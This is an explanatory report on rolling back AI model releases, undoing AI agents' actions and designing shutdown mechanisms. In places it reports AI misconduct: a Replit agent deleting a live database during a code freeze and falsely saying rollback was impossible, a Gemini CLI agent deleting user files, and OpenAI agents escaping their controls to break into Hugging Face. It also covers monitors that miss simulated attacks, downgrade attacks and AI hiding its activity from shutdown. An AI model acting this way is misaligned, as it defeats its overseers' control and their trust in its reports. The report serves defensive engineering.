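The incident continued after staff restored the file. A backlog of login attempts overloaded the customer dashboard from 14:40 to 15:30, and staff kept restarting other services until 17:06. They also reviewed and corrected the messages that an email filter had failed to move. This kind of clean-up is much easier for a deployer if every output carries the number of the release that produced it. Staff can then find the affected forecasts, recheck them and warn anyone who relied on them. Reversing actions in the outside world requires other methods.

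### What has to go back together

An AI system's behaviour depends on more than the model weights. If staff restore the old weights and change nothing else, they create a combination that may never have run before.

| Part | What can happen if it does not match the rest |
|---|---|
| Model weights | Old prompts and filters govern a model that nobody tested with them |
| Prompts | The old model follows instructions meant to correct the new model's habits |
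| Retrieval index and embedding model | Document searches return irrelevant passages |
| Agent memory | The old model continues from notes that the faulty version wrote |
| Tool definitions | The model calls a tool in a format that the tool no longer accepts |
| Safety filters | A filter tuned to one model misses the other's mistakes |
| Serving software and settings | The same weights give different answers |

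Staff may restore an earlier embedding model, which computes the lists of numbers that a search compares, without also restoring the index that model built. The search will then fail outright if the old and new lists differ in length, but if they have the same length, it will return poor results with no error message.

With two versions of each of the seven parts, there are 128 possible combinations. A team that tests only the complete old system and the complete new one has tested two of them. The usual remedy is a release manifest, a file that records the exact version of every part. Staff then roll back by restoring every part to the version listed in an earlier manifest, rather than restoring the model alone.

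Agent memory is the most awkward item on the list because it changes with use. Suppose a grid company restores a copy of its agent's memory from before Monday's faulty update. This removes any false entries the faulty version wrote, but also an accurate note that a line went out of service on Tuesday. Staff would have to check the newer entries and add the accurate ones back.

### Knight Capital

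The American brokerage Knight Capital made its losses worse by removing new software in August 2012, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). The system was not AI, but the mistake would be easy to repeat with AI.

Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. It still contained code for a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the part that told Power Peg when an order was complete, and did not retest the function. For a new trading programme in 2012, Knight wrote code to replace Power Peg and reused Power Peg's flag, a marker on an order, to activate the new code. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked.

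When trading opened on 1 August, seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth server, the flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it received no signal to stop. While looking for the cause, Knight's staff uninstalled the new code from the seven good servers. Incoming orders still carried the flag, so those servers began to run Power Peg as well. In about 45 minutes, the servers turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, and Knight lost over $460 million.

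The staff had restored the old software, but the orders still had their new meaning. The old software had also been broken for seven years, unnoticed because nobody used it. An earlier version is safe to restore only if it works with current inputs. Knight also had no guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Disconnecting it would have stopped the losses even if staff had not found the cause. An internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error before the market opened, but the emails were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them.

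### Faults with no new model behind them

In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had become worse. By 14 April the complaints were widespread enough for Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, to report on them. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* later traced them to three changes in the software around the model:

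| Change | Introduced | Ended | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort cut from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April, reverted | 34 |
| Bug that kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning after an idle hour | 26 March | 10 April, fixed | 15 |
| Prompt telling the model to keep its answers short | 16 April | 20 April, reverted | 4 |

The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic's tests did not reproduce the problems at first, and two unrelated experiments made the memory bug harder to find.

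Rolling back to the earlier model would not have removed the short-answer prompt. Anthropic released the prompt alongside a new model, Claude Opus 4.7, but it also applied to Opus 4.6, so a user who blamed the new model and went back to the old one would have kept the harmful instruction. In a broader set of tests, one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both models.

A similar episode in August and September 2025 came from the serving software. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, one bug sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong type of server. A routine change in how traffic was distributed later raised that share to 16% in the worst hour. Engineers also removed an old workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem, and this exposed a deeper bug that the workaround had been hiding. Anthropic rolled back the change for one model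 on 4 September, but for a second only on 12 September, after users reported similar trouble with it.

### Releasing a version so that it can be withdrawn

Companies can limit the damage from such faults by introducing a new version gradually. In a shadow release, the new version receives a copy of the live inputs, and the company records its answers without using them. A grid company could compare the old and new versions' production targets every five minutes at no risk to supply. It would not learn how the grid responds to the new targets, though, because the power stations never receive them. If the model runs as an agent, the company also has to block or simulate every tool that can change an outside system.

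In a canary release, the new version does a small share of the real work, and the company increases the share if nothing goes wrong. Cloudflare now releases some changes to its free customers first and moves more slowly with its most critical systems. A utility might start with a few batteries or one small region.

Canary releases are weak at finding rare faults. To have a 95% chance of encountering a fault that affects 1 decision in 1,000, a company needs about 3,000 decisions. A system that sends 288 targets a day takes more than ten days to reach that number, or more than 100 days if the new version sends only a tenth of the targets. Staff also have to recognise the fault when it occurs. Anthropic used canary groups in 2025 but still missed the bugs, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

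A blue-green release uses two complete copies of the system, called blue and green. Blue runs the service while staff install and test the new version on green. They then switch all traffic to green, and can switch it back if something goes wrong. This is the fastest way to return to the earlier version, but a fault in the new version affects all users at once, and blue must be able to read any data that green has written since the switch.

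The two copies need twice the computing capacity. If a company gives the old version's chips to the new one as soon as the switch looks successful, staff have to remove the new model before they can load the old one, and the service runs short of capacity in between. The three Claude Code problems lasted 4, 15 and 34 days. If other faults take as long to find, a company that gives up its spare capacity after a week will often be unable to return quickly to the old version when it finds one.

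Capacity also determines how fast a service catches up after an interruption. Suppose a hospital's scan-reading system normally uses 80% of its capacity and stops for three hours. If every scan waits, the backlog equals 2.4 hours of work at full capacity. The spare 20% would clear it in 12 hours. A reserve that increased capacity by 50% would cut that to about three and a half hours.

Some rollbacks can start automatically, for example when errors or delays exceed a set limit. Cloudflare's systems now reject configuration files they cannot read and keep using the last good one. Automatic rules work well for crashes and invalid outputs, but they probably would not have caught GPT-4o's sycophancy, because early users liked it.

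Automatic rollback rules can produce false alarms. If 5% of releases are bad, and a rule rolls back 90% of those and 5% of good releases, slightly more than half of its rollbacks will be unnecessary. That may be acceptable if going back is easy and safe, but not if each rollback removes a security fix or wipes recent data.

The Australian government's technical standard for AI divides the work between machines and people. *Statement 36* of the standard covers rollout and rollback in four criteria:

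- Criterion 120 calls for a full rollout and rollback strategy that protects data from corruption.
- Criterion 121 covers ways of dividing traffic between old and new versions, so that demand does not overwhelm a new system.
- Criterion 122 calls for tests and health checks before a version receives traffic, and suggests continuous checks during the release.
- Criterion 123 calls for a way back to the last stable version. The return should be automatic for critical failures that the agency has defined in advance, and people should analyse all other failures and decide what to do.

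All four criteria are recommendations. The standard requires agencies to phase in new versions and keep version control of their models, but an agency could comply in full without preparing to run the old models it stores. The criteria also don't cover some of the problems in the cases above. They set no time limit for a rollback and do not mention prompts, agent memory or reserved capacity.

### Why security systems block old versions

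Developers often release a new version to fix a weakness in the old one, such as a way around its safety rules or a security flaw in the software that runs it. Anyone who can make a system return to the old version can bring the weakness back.

In a rollback or downgrade attack, an attacker installs a genuine old release of a program to exploit a hole that a later release closed. Developers sign their releases with a code that only they can produce, and computers reject software without a valid signature, but they accept the old release because its signature is still valid. Secure update systems therefore keep a minimum version number and refuse anything older. Android phones can make this check each time they start. The same rule would stop a grid company's engineers from restoring last month's model in an emergency.

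Attackers can also exploit automatic rollback. If they can make the new version fail, perhaps by flooding it with inputs it handles badly, they can cause the system to downgrade itself. Similarly, attackers could once interrupt a web browser's secure connection until the browser tried again with an older, weaker protocol.

One compromise is a short list of earlier versions that remain acceptable. The security team signs the list, and the update system blocks a rollback to any other version. Each entry should identify a complete release, so that an attacker cannot combine parts of old releases. The list also needs its own version number, which can only go up, because otherwise an attacker could supply an old list. When staff find a serious weakness in a listed version, they issue a new list without that version.

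An attacker might block delivery of the new list, so each list should expire. If lists last 30 days, an attacker who blocks updates can keep using a withdrawn version for up to 30 days. But if they last one day, engineers cannot roll back when the signing service is down for more than a day, which could well happen during a wider emergency.

Sometimes no earlier version will be safe enough to list. If an old version's weakness is in the serving software, engineers can run the old weights on the repaired software, provided they have tested that combination beforehand. A weakness in the weights is harder to repair, though the deployer could still run the old model with fewer permissions, for example by letting it propose production targets but not send them.

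Security also conflicts with gradual release. Cloudflare used to send its bot-detection file to its whole network within minutes because attackers change their methods quickly, and a staged release gives them more time. But fast release contributed to a second outage on 5 December 2025, when engineers switched off an internal test tool through a system that Cloudflare describes as having no gradual release. The change exposed an old bug, and 28% of the applications on Cloudflare's network failed for about 25 minutes (Cloudflare, 2025).

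### When the provider retires the old version

A deployer that uses a hosted model can lose access to its old version despite careful preparation, because the provider decides how long to run it. The deployer may not know which version it is using. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that on 24 June 2026 the company updated "chat-latest", a name that points to whichever model ChatGPT currently uses for quick answers. An application that calls this name changes models without any action by its owner. A product name can also refer to more than one version. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), two different versions of GPT-5.6 Sol were in service in August, one in ChatGPT and the other in the company's programming and work tools. Where a provider offers dated version names, a deployer should use them.

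Providers also retire dated versions. OpenAI will shut down GPT-5 and o3 for developers on 11 December 2026, six months after it announced the date. It normally gives at least six months' notice for generally available models, but can give less for safety or compliance reasons. It gave three months' notice for the remaining versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The recommended replacement can change during the notice period. In August, OpenAI's *Deprecations* recommended replacing GPT-5 with GPT-5.6 Sol, and by November it recommended GPT-6.1 Sol.

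Notice is useful for rollback only if some of it remains after the deployer has moved. If testing and moving to a new model takes 45 days, the time left for going back is:

| Minimum notice | Time left with the old version |
|---|---|
| Six months (OpenAI, generally available models) | About four and a half months |
| 60 days (Anthropic's *Model deprecations*) | 15 days |
| 14 days (the cloud host DigitalOcean) | None: the old model ends 31 days before the new one is ready |

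A deployer that buys access to a model through another company must also track that company's retirement dates. Snowflake's *Cortex model deprecations for May 2026* set 1 May as the end date for Claude Opus 4 on its data platform, while Anthropic's own service was due to offer the model until 15 June, according to Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*. On Microsoft's Azure cloud, a deployer can let an expiring version upgrade automatically or stay on it until requests fail, according to an answer on Microsoft Learn (2026). Upgrading automatically keeps the service running on a model that the deployer may not have tested, while staying on the old version will interrupt the service unless someone acts.

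Other parts of the system can disappear with the model or separately from it. When OpenAI shuts down a base model, it also shuts down the models fine-tuned from it. From 6 January 2027, even existing customers will be unable to start new training jobs on its self-service platform. OpenAI also scheduled its stored prompts and evaluation platform to shut down on 30 November 2026. A deployer that kept its prompts and test cases only there would be unable to restore an old configuration or check that it worked.

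Providers retire models partly because computing capacity is limited, which also makes it hard for deployers to keep an old version ready. Anthropic says that it retires models to make room for new ones. It has promised to preserve the weights and hopes to offer past models again one day, but a control room cannot use a preserved model until then. OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date, which a large utility might be able to afford. An open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, is a more dependable option. Snowflake also withdrew two of OpenAI's open-weight models on 1 May, but a deployer with its own copy and enough computing power could keep running them.

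## Undoing the actions of AI agents

Restoring last week's model does not undo the orders, messages and switching commands that the newer model sent. Restoring an agent's memory to an earlier point can also cause it to repeat some of them. If staff return an agent to its state at noon, it loses its record of the generator it hired at 12:30 and may hire a second one, while the hire firm still delivers the first and bills for it.

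### Three classes of action

Staff can reverse some of an agent's actions exactly. For example, if an agent changes a setting and someone has saved the old value, staff can restore it.

Some actions of AI agents can only be compensated for. A refund returns a payment, but the customer has gone without the money for a few days, and the bank may keep a fee.

Actions in the third class cannot be undone. Examples include exposing data that a stranger then reads, operating on a patient, and burning out a transformer, which has to be replaced.

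How reversible an action is depends on timing as well as on the kind of action. An email can be canceled while it waits in an outbox but not after it has been sent. Deleting a file is reversible if a recent backup exists. Engineers can therefore make some actions easier to undo, and this is the aim of much of the work on undo.

### Methods for undoing

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of restoring files after an agent's failed step. Two restore commands in Git, the usual tool for tracking versions of code, each left a median of 73 differences from the state they were meant to restore. The task could not continue in any of 15 trials, because Git did not track everything the agent had changed. Adding a clean-up command allowed the task to continue in 12 of 15 trials. The paper's own system, also called Cordon, keeps an agent's changes in a separate copy until it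 has checked them. It discarded the failed step's changes in about 4 milliseconds, and the task continued in all 15 trials.

Checkpoints work only on systems that the company controls. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) leaves them out of its main comparison because nobody can take a snapshot of a remote payment or cloud service. Restoring a checkpoint can also remove too much. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) describes a user of the coding agent Aider who lost their own recent work when they undid a bad edit.

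A transaction log lists each action with its recipient, the value before the change and the reply. The log doesn't reverse anything, but without it staff may not know what to reverse. The agent's software should begin each entry before the action starts, so that there is a record even if a crash interrupts the action.

Delayed commitment holds an action back until the rest of the task has succeeded. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis et al., 2026) tested this with 500 emails that should never have gone out, because another part of the task had failed or changed. A system that relied on compensation sent 400 of them, and one that restored a checkpoint and tried again sent 200. Atomix, which queued each email until the end, sent none, and it still delivered all 500 valid emails in a matching test. Holding actions back causes delay, which a grid can't always tolerate. It also doesn't fully protect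 a task that ends with two final actions, because the second can fail after the first has gone out.

Compensating transactions come from database research. In their 1987 paper *Sagas*, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem considered long tasks that would block other users if the database kept data locked until the end. They split each task into steps T₁ to Tₙ and paired steps with compensating steps, such as C₁ for T₁. If the task fails after step j, the system runs Cⱼ, then Cⱼ₋₁, and so on back to C₁. The task either finishes or ends with every completed step compensated. The drawback is that other users can see and act on the intermediate results.

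Several recent systems apply sagas to AI agents. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) first retries a failed action, then asks the model for an alternative, and only then works back through the log, undoing each action before the ones it depended on. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a similar system can undo an action only if a compensating action exists and succeeds.

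### Undoing a four-step task

Suppose a grid company plans to repair line A tonight, which would cut off 4,000 customers for two hours. It asks an agent to avoid the cut, and the agent takes four steps:

| Step | Action | How to undo it | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Raises the load limit for line B in the control software | Restore the saved limit | Nothing |
| 2 | Hires a mobile generator to support line B | Cancel the hire | A cancellation fee |
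| 3 | Moves the customers from line A to line B | Move them back | Slight wear on the switches |
| 4 | Texts the customers that tonight's power cut is off | Send a correction | Plans that customers have already changed |

In the afternoon, engineers find a damaged joint on line B and decide that it cannot carry the extra load overnight. The company has to undo the steps in the order 4, 3, 2, 1.

The company sends the correction first because customers need time to prepare for the cut. It then moves them back to line A before sending the generator away, since line B would otherwise carry the extra load without support. It restores the old limit last because automatic protection might disconnect the line if the limit fell while the load was still high.

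Even after a perfect reversal, a customer who uses a dialysis machine at home may have read the first message, sent back a borrowed battery and missed the correction. The company could have avoided this by holding the text until engineers had inspected line B under load, which would have done more good than any compensation afterwards.

### When the confirmation gets lost

An agent can only undo or repeat an action sensibly if it knows whether the action happened. Suppose the hire firm accepts the generator order, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives, so the agent sees an error. If it orders again, the company gets two generators, and if it gives up, the company may pay for one it doesn't know about.

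Sah and colleagues measured how agents handle a lost confirmation. They ran 12 office and cloud tasks in many pairs, each with one normal run and one in which the confirmation was lost. Two small open models completed 84% of the normal runs. In the pairs where the normal run succeeded, they recovered from the lost confirmation only 47% of the time. Agents that simply tried again duplicated an action in 53% of all trials.

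Newer models did no better. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 completed 79% of normal runs, but when they simply retried after a lost confirmation, they recovered in only 21% of the pairs where the normal run had succeeded.

The best remedy was for the receiving services to track idempotency keys, which are codes attached to requests so that a service can recognise a repeat and ignore it. Only three of the 12 services tracked these keys, and recovery with them reached 33%. When the researchers added support to all 12, recovery rose to 97%, with no duplicates. A deployer could therefore gain more by requiring its suppliers to support idempotency keys than by buying a better model.

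Interruptions in the middle of an action were harder to recover from. On four multi-part tasks, simple retries never worked. Checking the state before retrying worked 26% of the time, but only on one of the tasks. On another, the agent could not continue because the interrupted operation had left a lock on the files that the agent could not remove.

### Agents with an undo function

A wrong repair can make a cloud outage worse, so agents that repair cloud services need a way to undo their changes. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) built STRATUS, a group of agents that find a fault, diagnose it and attempt a repair. Before each attempt, the system records the current state. It then runs at most 20 commands and calculates a severity score from the number of alerts, broken service guarantees and failed machines. The system keeps the repair if the score is no higher than before. Otherwise, an undo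 agent reverses the commands, starting with the latest. The system refuses commands it cannot undo or replaces them with ones it can. For example, it moves a file to backup storage instead of deleting it.

The researchers tried STRATUS on 13 repair problems from a benchmark called AIOpsLab, with the same model, GPT-4o, in every row:

| Agent | Problems solved | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
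| Best rival agent | 6 of 13 | 223 seconds | $0.21 |
| STRATUS, one attempt only | 2 of 13 | 73 seconds | $0.16 |
| STRATUS, retries without undo | 3 of 13 | 1,222 seconds | $0.93 |
| STRATUS, retries with undo | 9 of 13 | 812 seconds | $0.88 |

Retrying helped very little unless the system first undid the failed attempt. Undoing it first also took less time than retrying from a damaged state. The sample is small and GPT-4o is now an old model, so the gap between the rows is more informative than the rates themselves. On a second benchmark, STRATUS solved nine of 18 problems (50%), while the rival solved about 9%. In eight problems, however, STRATUS relied on restarting the failing components, which made the artificial fault disappear but would not fix a lasting fault such as a wrong setting.

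STRATUS guarantees that severity never ends up higher than it began, but only if undo restores the old state exactly, which the paper acknowledges is hard where outside systems are involved. Severity can still rise during an attempt. In one of the paper's examples, it goes from 12 to 18 before falling to 9, and users would experience the worse service in the meantime. A grid company could not accept a repair that blacks out a city for a minute, even if the undo agent then worked perfectly.

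Other systems have been faster but were tested in easier environments. In simulated customer service for a shop, Mohammadi and colleagues made 30% of tool calls fail. Atomix still finished 57% of tasks cleanly, while most alternatives finished 0–7%. Restoring a checkpoint and replaying did about as well, at 53%, but this is the method that sent 200 unwanted emails. Atomix added only microseconds to each call. When someone had to approve risky steps and approved them all, Cordon made tasks 23% longer on average, though it used fewer model calls.

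*SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) describes a security agent that responds to intruders on a computer network under three levels of permission. It can gather information freely. It can take reversible steps, such as quarantining an inbox, once a second program has checked the evidence. It needs a person's approval for anything irreversible. The agent must also supply a script for reversing each action it proposes.

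On eight days of recorded network traffic, the agent found 87% of the attacks, and 91% of its alarms were correct. The other 9% were false alarms, for which staff would need the reversal scripts. The evaluation measured detection and speed but did not run the scripts.

Evidence from everyday use is much scarcer. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) found only one study with production evidence on agent applications. Hapuarachchi searched public records on 50 agent systems and found 128 reports of someone using a recovery feature in real work. The run recovered fully in 19, partly in 54 and not at all in 45, with the rest unclear. Rollback succeeded fully in one of the 15 reports on it. Most reports came from bug trackers, where people rarely write about successful recoveries, so these counts are not failure rates. None of the 38 systems in practical use offered compensating actions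 for what an agent had done in outside systems.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from the software company Replit. The agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies (Fortune (2025)). Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning nothing was to change, and had told the agent not to proceed without approval.

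The agent then told Lemkin that rollback was impossible. He tried it anyway, and it worked, according to his posts, which LatestLY reproduces. The product description quoted by The Stack listed database changes as covered by rollback. Fortune does not report how long the recovery took or whether any recent entries were missing.

Lemkin could recover the data because a saved copy existed and the agent had not destroyed it. If he had believed the agent, he would have lost the data even though the undo function worked. Staff should therefore use their own tests and documents to learn what they can restore, and keep backups where the agent has no permission to delete them. Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones, improving its rollback and starting work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. The separation probably matters most, since an agent confined to a test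 database cannot delete live data by mistake.

### Acting alone only when reversible

The SENTINEL-RL permissions follow the popular rule that an agent may act alone if people can undo the action, and must otherwise ask. The rule is appealing because it directs people's limited attention to the decisions they cannot correct later, but it also has several weaknesses.

The labels can be wrong. When Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately mislabelled emails, Atomix sent 300 of the 500 unwanted ones, up from none. Even careful designers can disagree about labels. Vallabhaneni and colleagues class ending a live session as reversible and disconnecting a computer as irreversible, but staff can reconnect a computer, and a user whose session ends may lose an hour's work.

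*EvoUndo* (2026) compares the state before and after a change and rejects the change if it had any effect that the agent had not declared. This works inside a test environment, but it misses effects that the software cannot observe, such as a customer reading a message.

A series of reversible steps can also have an irreversible result. Suppose an agent may lower a battery's charge by two percentage points without asking for approval, because staff can recharge it. After 40 such steps the battery has lost 80 points, and if the evening peak comes before anyone recharges it, customers lose power. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) warns that some failures of this kind appear only after repeated small decisions. A limit on the total change since the last human review would catch the problem in the battery example.

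Some combinations of actions are harder to catch with a simple limit. In an example from *Cordon*, an agent reads a log that contains a secret key, summarises it and sends the summary to a staff channel. Each step is routine, but together they disclose the key. On 45 tasks with such hidden risks, defences modelled on existing products stopped 14 before any harm. Cordon, which examines all of a task's pending effects together, stopped all 45. The researchers built the tasks around the kinds of risk that Cordon looks for, so it would probably do less well on other tasks.

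Other people may rely on an agent's action before it is reversed. If an agent publishes a wrong electricity price and corrects it ten minutes later, the correction does not undo the purchases that factories made in between. An action that others can see is reversible only until someone relies on it, so a label that marks it as reversible should include a time limit.

Asking a person is not always a strong safeguard either. Hapuarachchi collected 22 reports of human approval or interruption, of which seven described a full recovery and nine a failure. In one report, a user of Google's Gemini CLI clicked "allow always" on a stuck installation, and the agent then deleted files in the user's home folders.

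Finally, the rule is wrong to treat waiting as always safe. If an intruder is copying files at 100 megabytes a second, a ten-minute wait for permission to disconnect the computer lets them take another 60 gigabytes, which nobody can get back. DeBardeleben suggests setting an agent's limits by the possible harm, the uncertainty and the chance of noticing a failure, as well as by reversibility. A company could then approve a few drastic actions in advance for emergencies, while still requiring permission for small, reversible ones whose effects nobody would notice.

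## Shutdown mechanisms and what they can stop

Undoing an AI agent's harmful commands achieves little while it is still sending more, so staff have to stop it first. Refineries and chemical plants have used automatic emergency stops for decades. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an analysis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites these systems as the established form of what politicians now want for AI.

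### How a plant shuts itself down

A plant's ordinary control system keeps pressures and temperatures where operators want them. A separate safety instrumented system acts only when a measurement passes a safety limit. Suppose a gas burner heats a vessel of liquid. A sensor measures the pressure, and a logic unit compares the reading with a fixed limit. If the pressure is too high, the logic unit triggers the final actuator, a valve that cuts off the gas. The burner goes out, the vessel cools, and the plant is in a safe state.

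The safety system has its own sensor, logic and valve, because a fault in the ordinary controls could cause the high pressure and also hide it. Electric power holds the valve open against a spring, so the valve also closes if the power fails. Many plants fit three sensors and shut down when two agree, so that one broken sensor can't cause a false shutdown or prevent a necessary one. After a shutdown, someone usually has to reset the system by hand.

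Most of this design would suit an AI system, but the sensor is a problem. Pressure can be measured against a known limit, while no instrument gives a comparable reading of whether an AI system is misbehaving. Companies use other AI models as monitors instead. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports a test in which Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitors missed 20 of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight in all ten. The figures come from a report on Claude Opus 4.6, which is no longer current, and monitoring may have improved since.

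A grid company can avoid part of this problem by measuring its equipment instead of the AI. A relay that disconnects an overloaded power line works the same way whether the bad command came from a person, a model or an attacker. However, it protects only against dangers that engineers have expressed as a limit. It would not react to an AI system that drained the batteries before the evening peak, because every current and voltage would look normal until the batteries ran out.

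### Services with no safe "off"

Industrial systems often still need attention after a shutdown. Control rods stop the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor within seconds, but the fuel still gives off heat, at first about 7% of full power, and pumps have to remove it. At Fukushima in 2011, the running reactors shut down as designed after the earthquake, but they melted down because the tsunami then knocked out the power for cooling.

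Other services cannot stop at all. A patient who depends on a ventilator may die within minutes if it stops, so a nurse has to squeeze a hand-operated bag until another machine is ready. If an air traffic control centre fails, the aircraft overhead keep flying, so controllers can hold departures on the ground, leave more space between aircraft and pass those already flying to neighbouring centres. This reduced operation handles less traffic but still gets the aircraft in the air down safely.

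A grid company that wants to stop its balancing AI needs a similar handover. Staff would start the fallback program and give it the current state of the grid, such as the output of each power station and the charge in each battery. The program would calculate targets alongside the AI for a few minutes while staff checked the program's targets. Staff would then set the power stations to accept commands only from the fallback before stopping the AI.

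If the AI is already doing damage, staff should block its commands before running checks on the fallback, even if this means a rough start for the fallback. Otherwise, the AI stays in charge during the checks. Staff also can't rely on the AI's description of the grid, which may be wrong, so the fallback needs its own connection to the sensors, set up long before an emergency.

### Who can stop what

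Feldgoise and colleagues divide AI shutdown into levels, from the chips and buildings that run a model to the software and networks through which it acts. Each level has an "intervention owner", the party with technical control over shutdown at that level, which may be neither the developer nor the owner of the AI system. At every level, some actions are narrow and others broad. The table applies this scheme to a grid company that uses a hosted model over the internet. The last row is an addition to the CSET analysis.

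| Level | Who controls it | Narrow action | Broad action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent software | Grid company | End one session | Withdraw the credentials of every agent |
| Access to the model | Model provider | Block one customer's key | Withdraw the model from all customers |
| Network | Grid company, cloud and internet companies | Block one address | Cut the connections among many addresses |
| Chips and buildings | Data-centre operator | Disconnect one chip | Switch off the data centre |
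| Power stations and batteries | Their operators | Refuse one type of command | Refuse all commands from the AI |

The grid company can take the actions at the top of the table and, if it has agreed this with the power stations, those at the bottom. These actions also disturb other people least. If the provider withdraws the model or the operator switches off the data centre, customers whose work has nothing to do with the grid lose service too.

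Some products already let an operator choose how much to shut down. Axios describes one from MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, that can stop a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. It also blocks the credentials the agent needs to work. Researchers have also proposed finer control over hardware. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists limits on the connections between chips, along with switches that disable the chips.

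According to Feldgoise and colleagues, people choosing a switch first need to know where the incident comes from, which action would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that action and how to reach them, and how to check that it worked. Suppose the production targets suddenly look wrong. If someone has stolen the company's access key and is sending requests with it, staff can withdraw the key. If the provider has released a faulty update, staff can return to the earlier version. If a broken sensor is supplying false readings, stopping the AI may not help, because the fallback may use the same sensor.

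Staff may have only minutes to tell these cases apart. A company could work out most of the other answers in advance, including the provider's emergency telephone number and which of its own staff are allowed to call it. A message that the agent has stopped is not enough to confirm that the shutdown worked, because a control can operate without having the intended effect, as in Han and Boyle's delivery example. The grid company would need to check that no new commands from the AI were reaching the power stations.

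### Throttle, restrict, suspend, shut down

Staff who are unsure what is wrong can begin with a partial measure. For the balancing system, the steps might look like this:

| Step | What staff do | What keeps working |
|---|---|---|
| Throttle | Accept a new target every 30 minutes instead of every five | Balancing, less precisely |
| Restrict a function | Let the AI propose targets but not send them | Forecasts and advice, while operators send the targets |
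| Suspend | Block all of the AI's access but keep its memory and logs | The fallback |
| Shut down | Stop the software, cancel its credentials and require approval to restart | The fallback, until a review is complete |

Suspension preserves evidence. If staff shut down an agent and its memory disappears, they may never find out why it failed.

*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets out an early version of this approach for developers of advanced models. It describes five kinds of correction: restricting particular users, limiting how often people can use the model, removing capabilities or features, prohibiting certain uses, and shutting the model down. Developers can combine these, for example by blocking autonomous operation only in high-stakes applications. Shutdown ranges from taking a model off the market to cutting its power or destroying it. All five corrections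 apply only to models that the developer still controls.

O'Brien and colleagues describe two hypothetical cases that are relevant to utilities. In the first, criminals and political groups misuse a model through large numbers of automated agents. The developer limits every customer's prompts per hour, except for pre-approved customers in areas such as emergency services and energy. In the second, attackers find ways around the model's filters faster than the developer can close them. The developer considers leaving pre-approved customers connected, but cuts off everyone because attackers could break into those customers' accounts. Pre-approval would therefore protect a grid company from mild restrictions but not from a full shutdown. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to agree on fallbacks with safety-critical customers in advance.

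Throttling works best against harm that grows with the number of requests, such as spam or mass hacking. It does much less when a single command can cause the harm. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, gives Anthropic's limits as 50 requests a minute for its lowest tier of customers and 4,000 for a high one. Moving a customer from the higher limit to the lower would cut its maximum use by almost 99%. A balancing system that makes one request every five minutes would be unaffected, since the lower limit still allows 250 requests in that time.

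Ansari rates the off-switch for hosted models as deployable today and finds that four large providers (Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) offer at least part of it. Anthropic documents a sequence from throttling to suspension to termination, and Google has a procedure for withdrawing consent to use certain advanced models. But the rating is generous for emergencies, because the evidence for Amazon and OpenAI consists of procedures for retiring old models with notice, which would be useless if a model had to stop within the hour. Ansari also warns that the off-switch is inadequate against a skilled adversary who retrains the model, although controls outside the model may still work.

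A shutdown procedure also has to specify what happens when nobody reacts to an alarm. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their intended controls and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Under the procedure OpenAI introduced afterwards, as Axios describes it, an AI monitor reads other agents' reasoning and alerts staff to apparent danger. Staff must then pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, so they must pause it even if they are still unsure. OpenAI says the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, though detecting a past incident is easier than detecting a new one.

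A utility could copy this rule only if it had a fallback ready. Thirty minutes is also a long time for a grid, because the balancing AI would send six more sets of targets in that time. It would probably be safer to restrict the AI to proposals immediately and give staff 30 minutes to decide whether to suspend it.

### Cutting off the electricity

People often treat cutting the power as the last resort for stopping an AI system. *What even is an AI kill switch?* (Hall, 2026) reports that Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND considers a local cut-off "probably technically trivial" where a company controls the servers, but regards stopping a system worldwide as almost impossible. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University, concludes that US authorities could not lawfully cut the power to an out-of-control AI quickly.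 These views are compatible, because Vermeer has in mind a company that is willing to unplug its own machines, while the white paper covers what a government could do if nobody with access to the power supply were willing or able to cut it.

The white paper places electricity at the top of a ladder of six responses, because cutting it is the least precise and most expensive:

| Rung | Action | Who acts | Why it can fail |
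|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor | Developer, deployer | The AI hides its activity, or nobody watches closely enough |
| 2 | Disconnect it voluntarily and cancel its credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The agent has accounts or credentials that nobody knows about |
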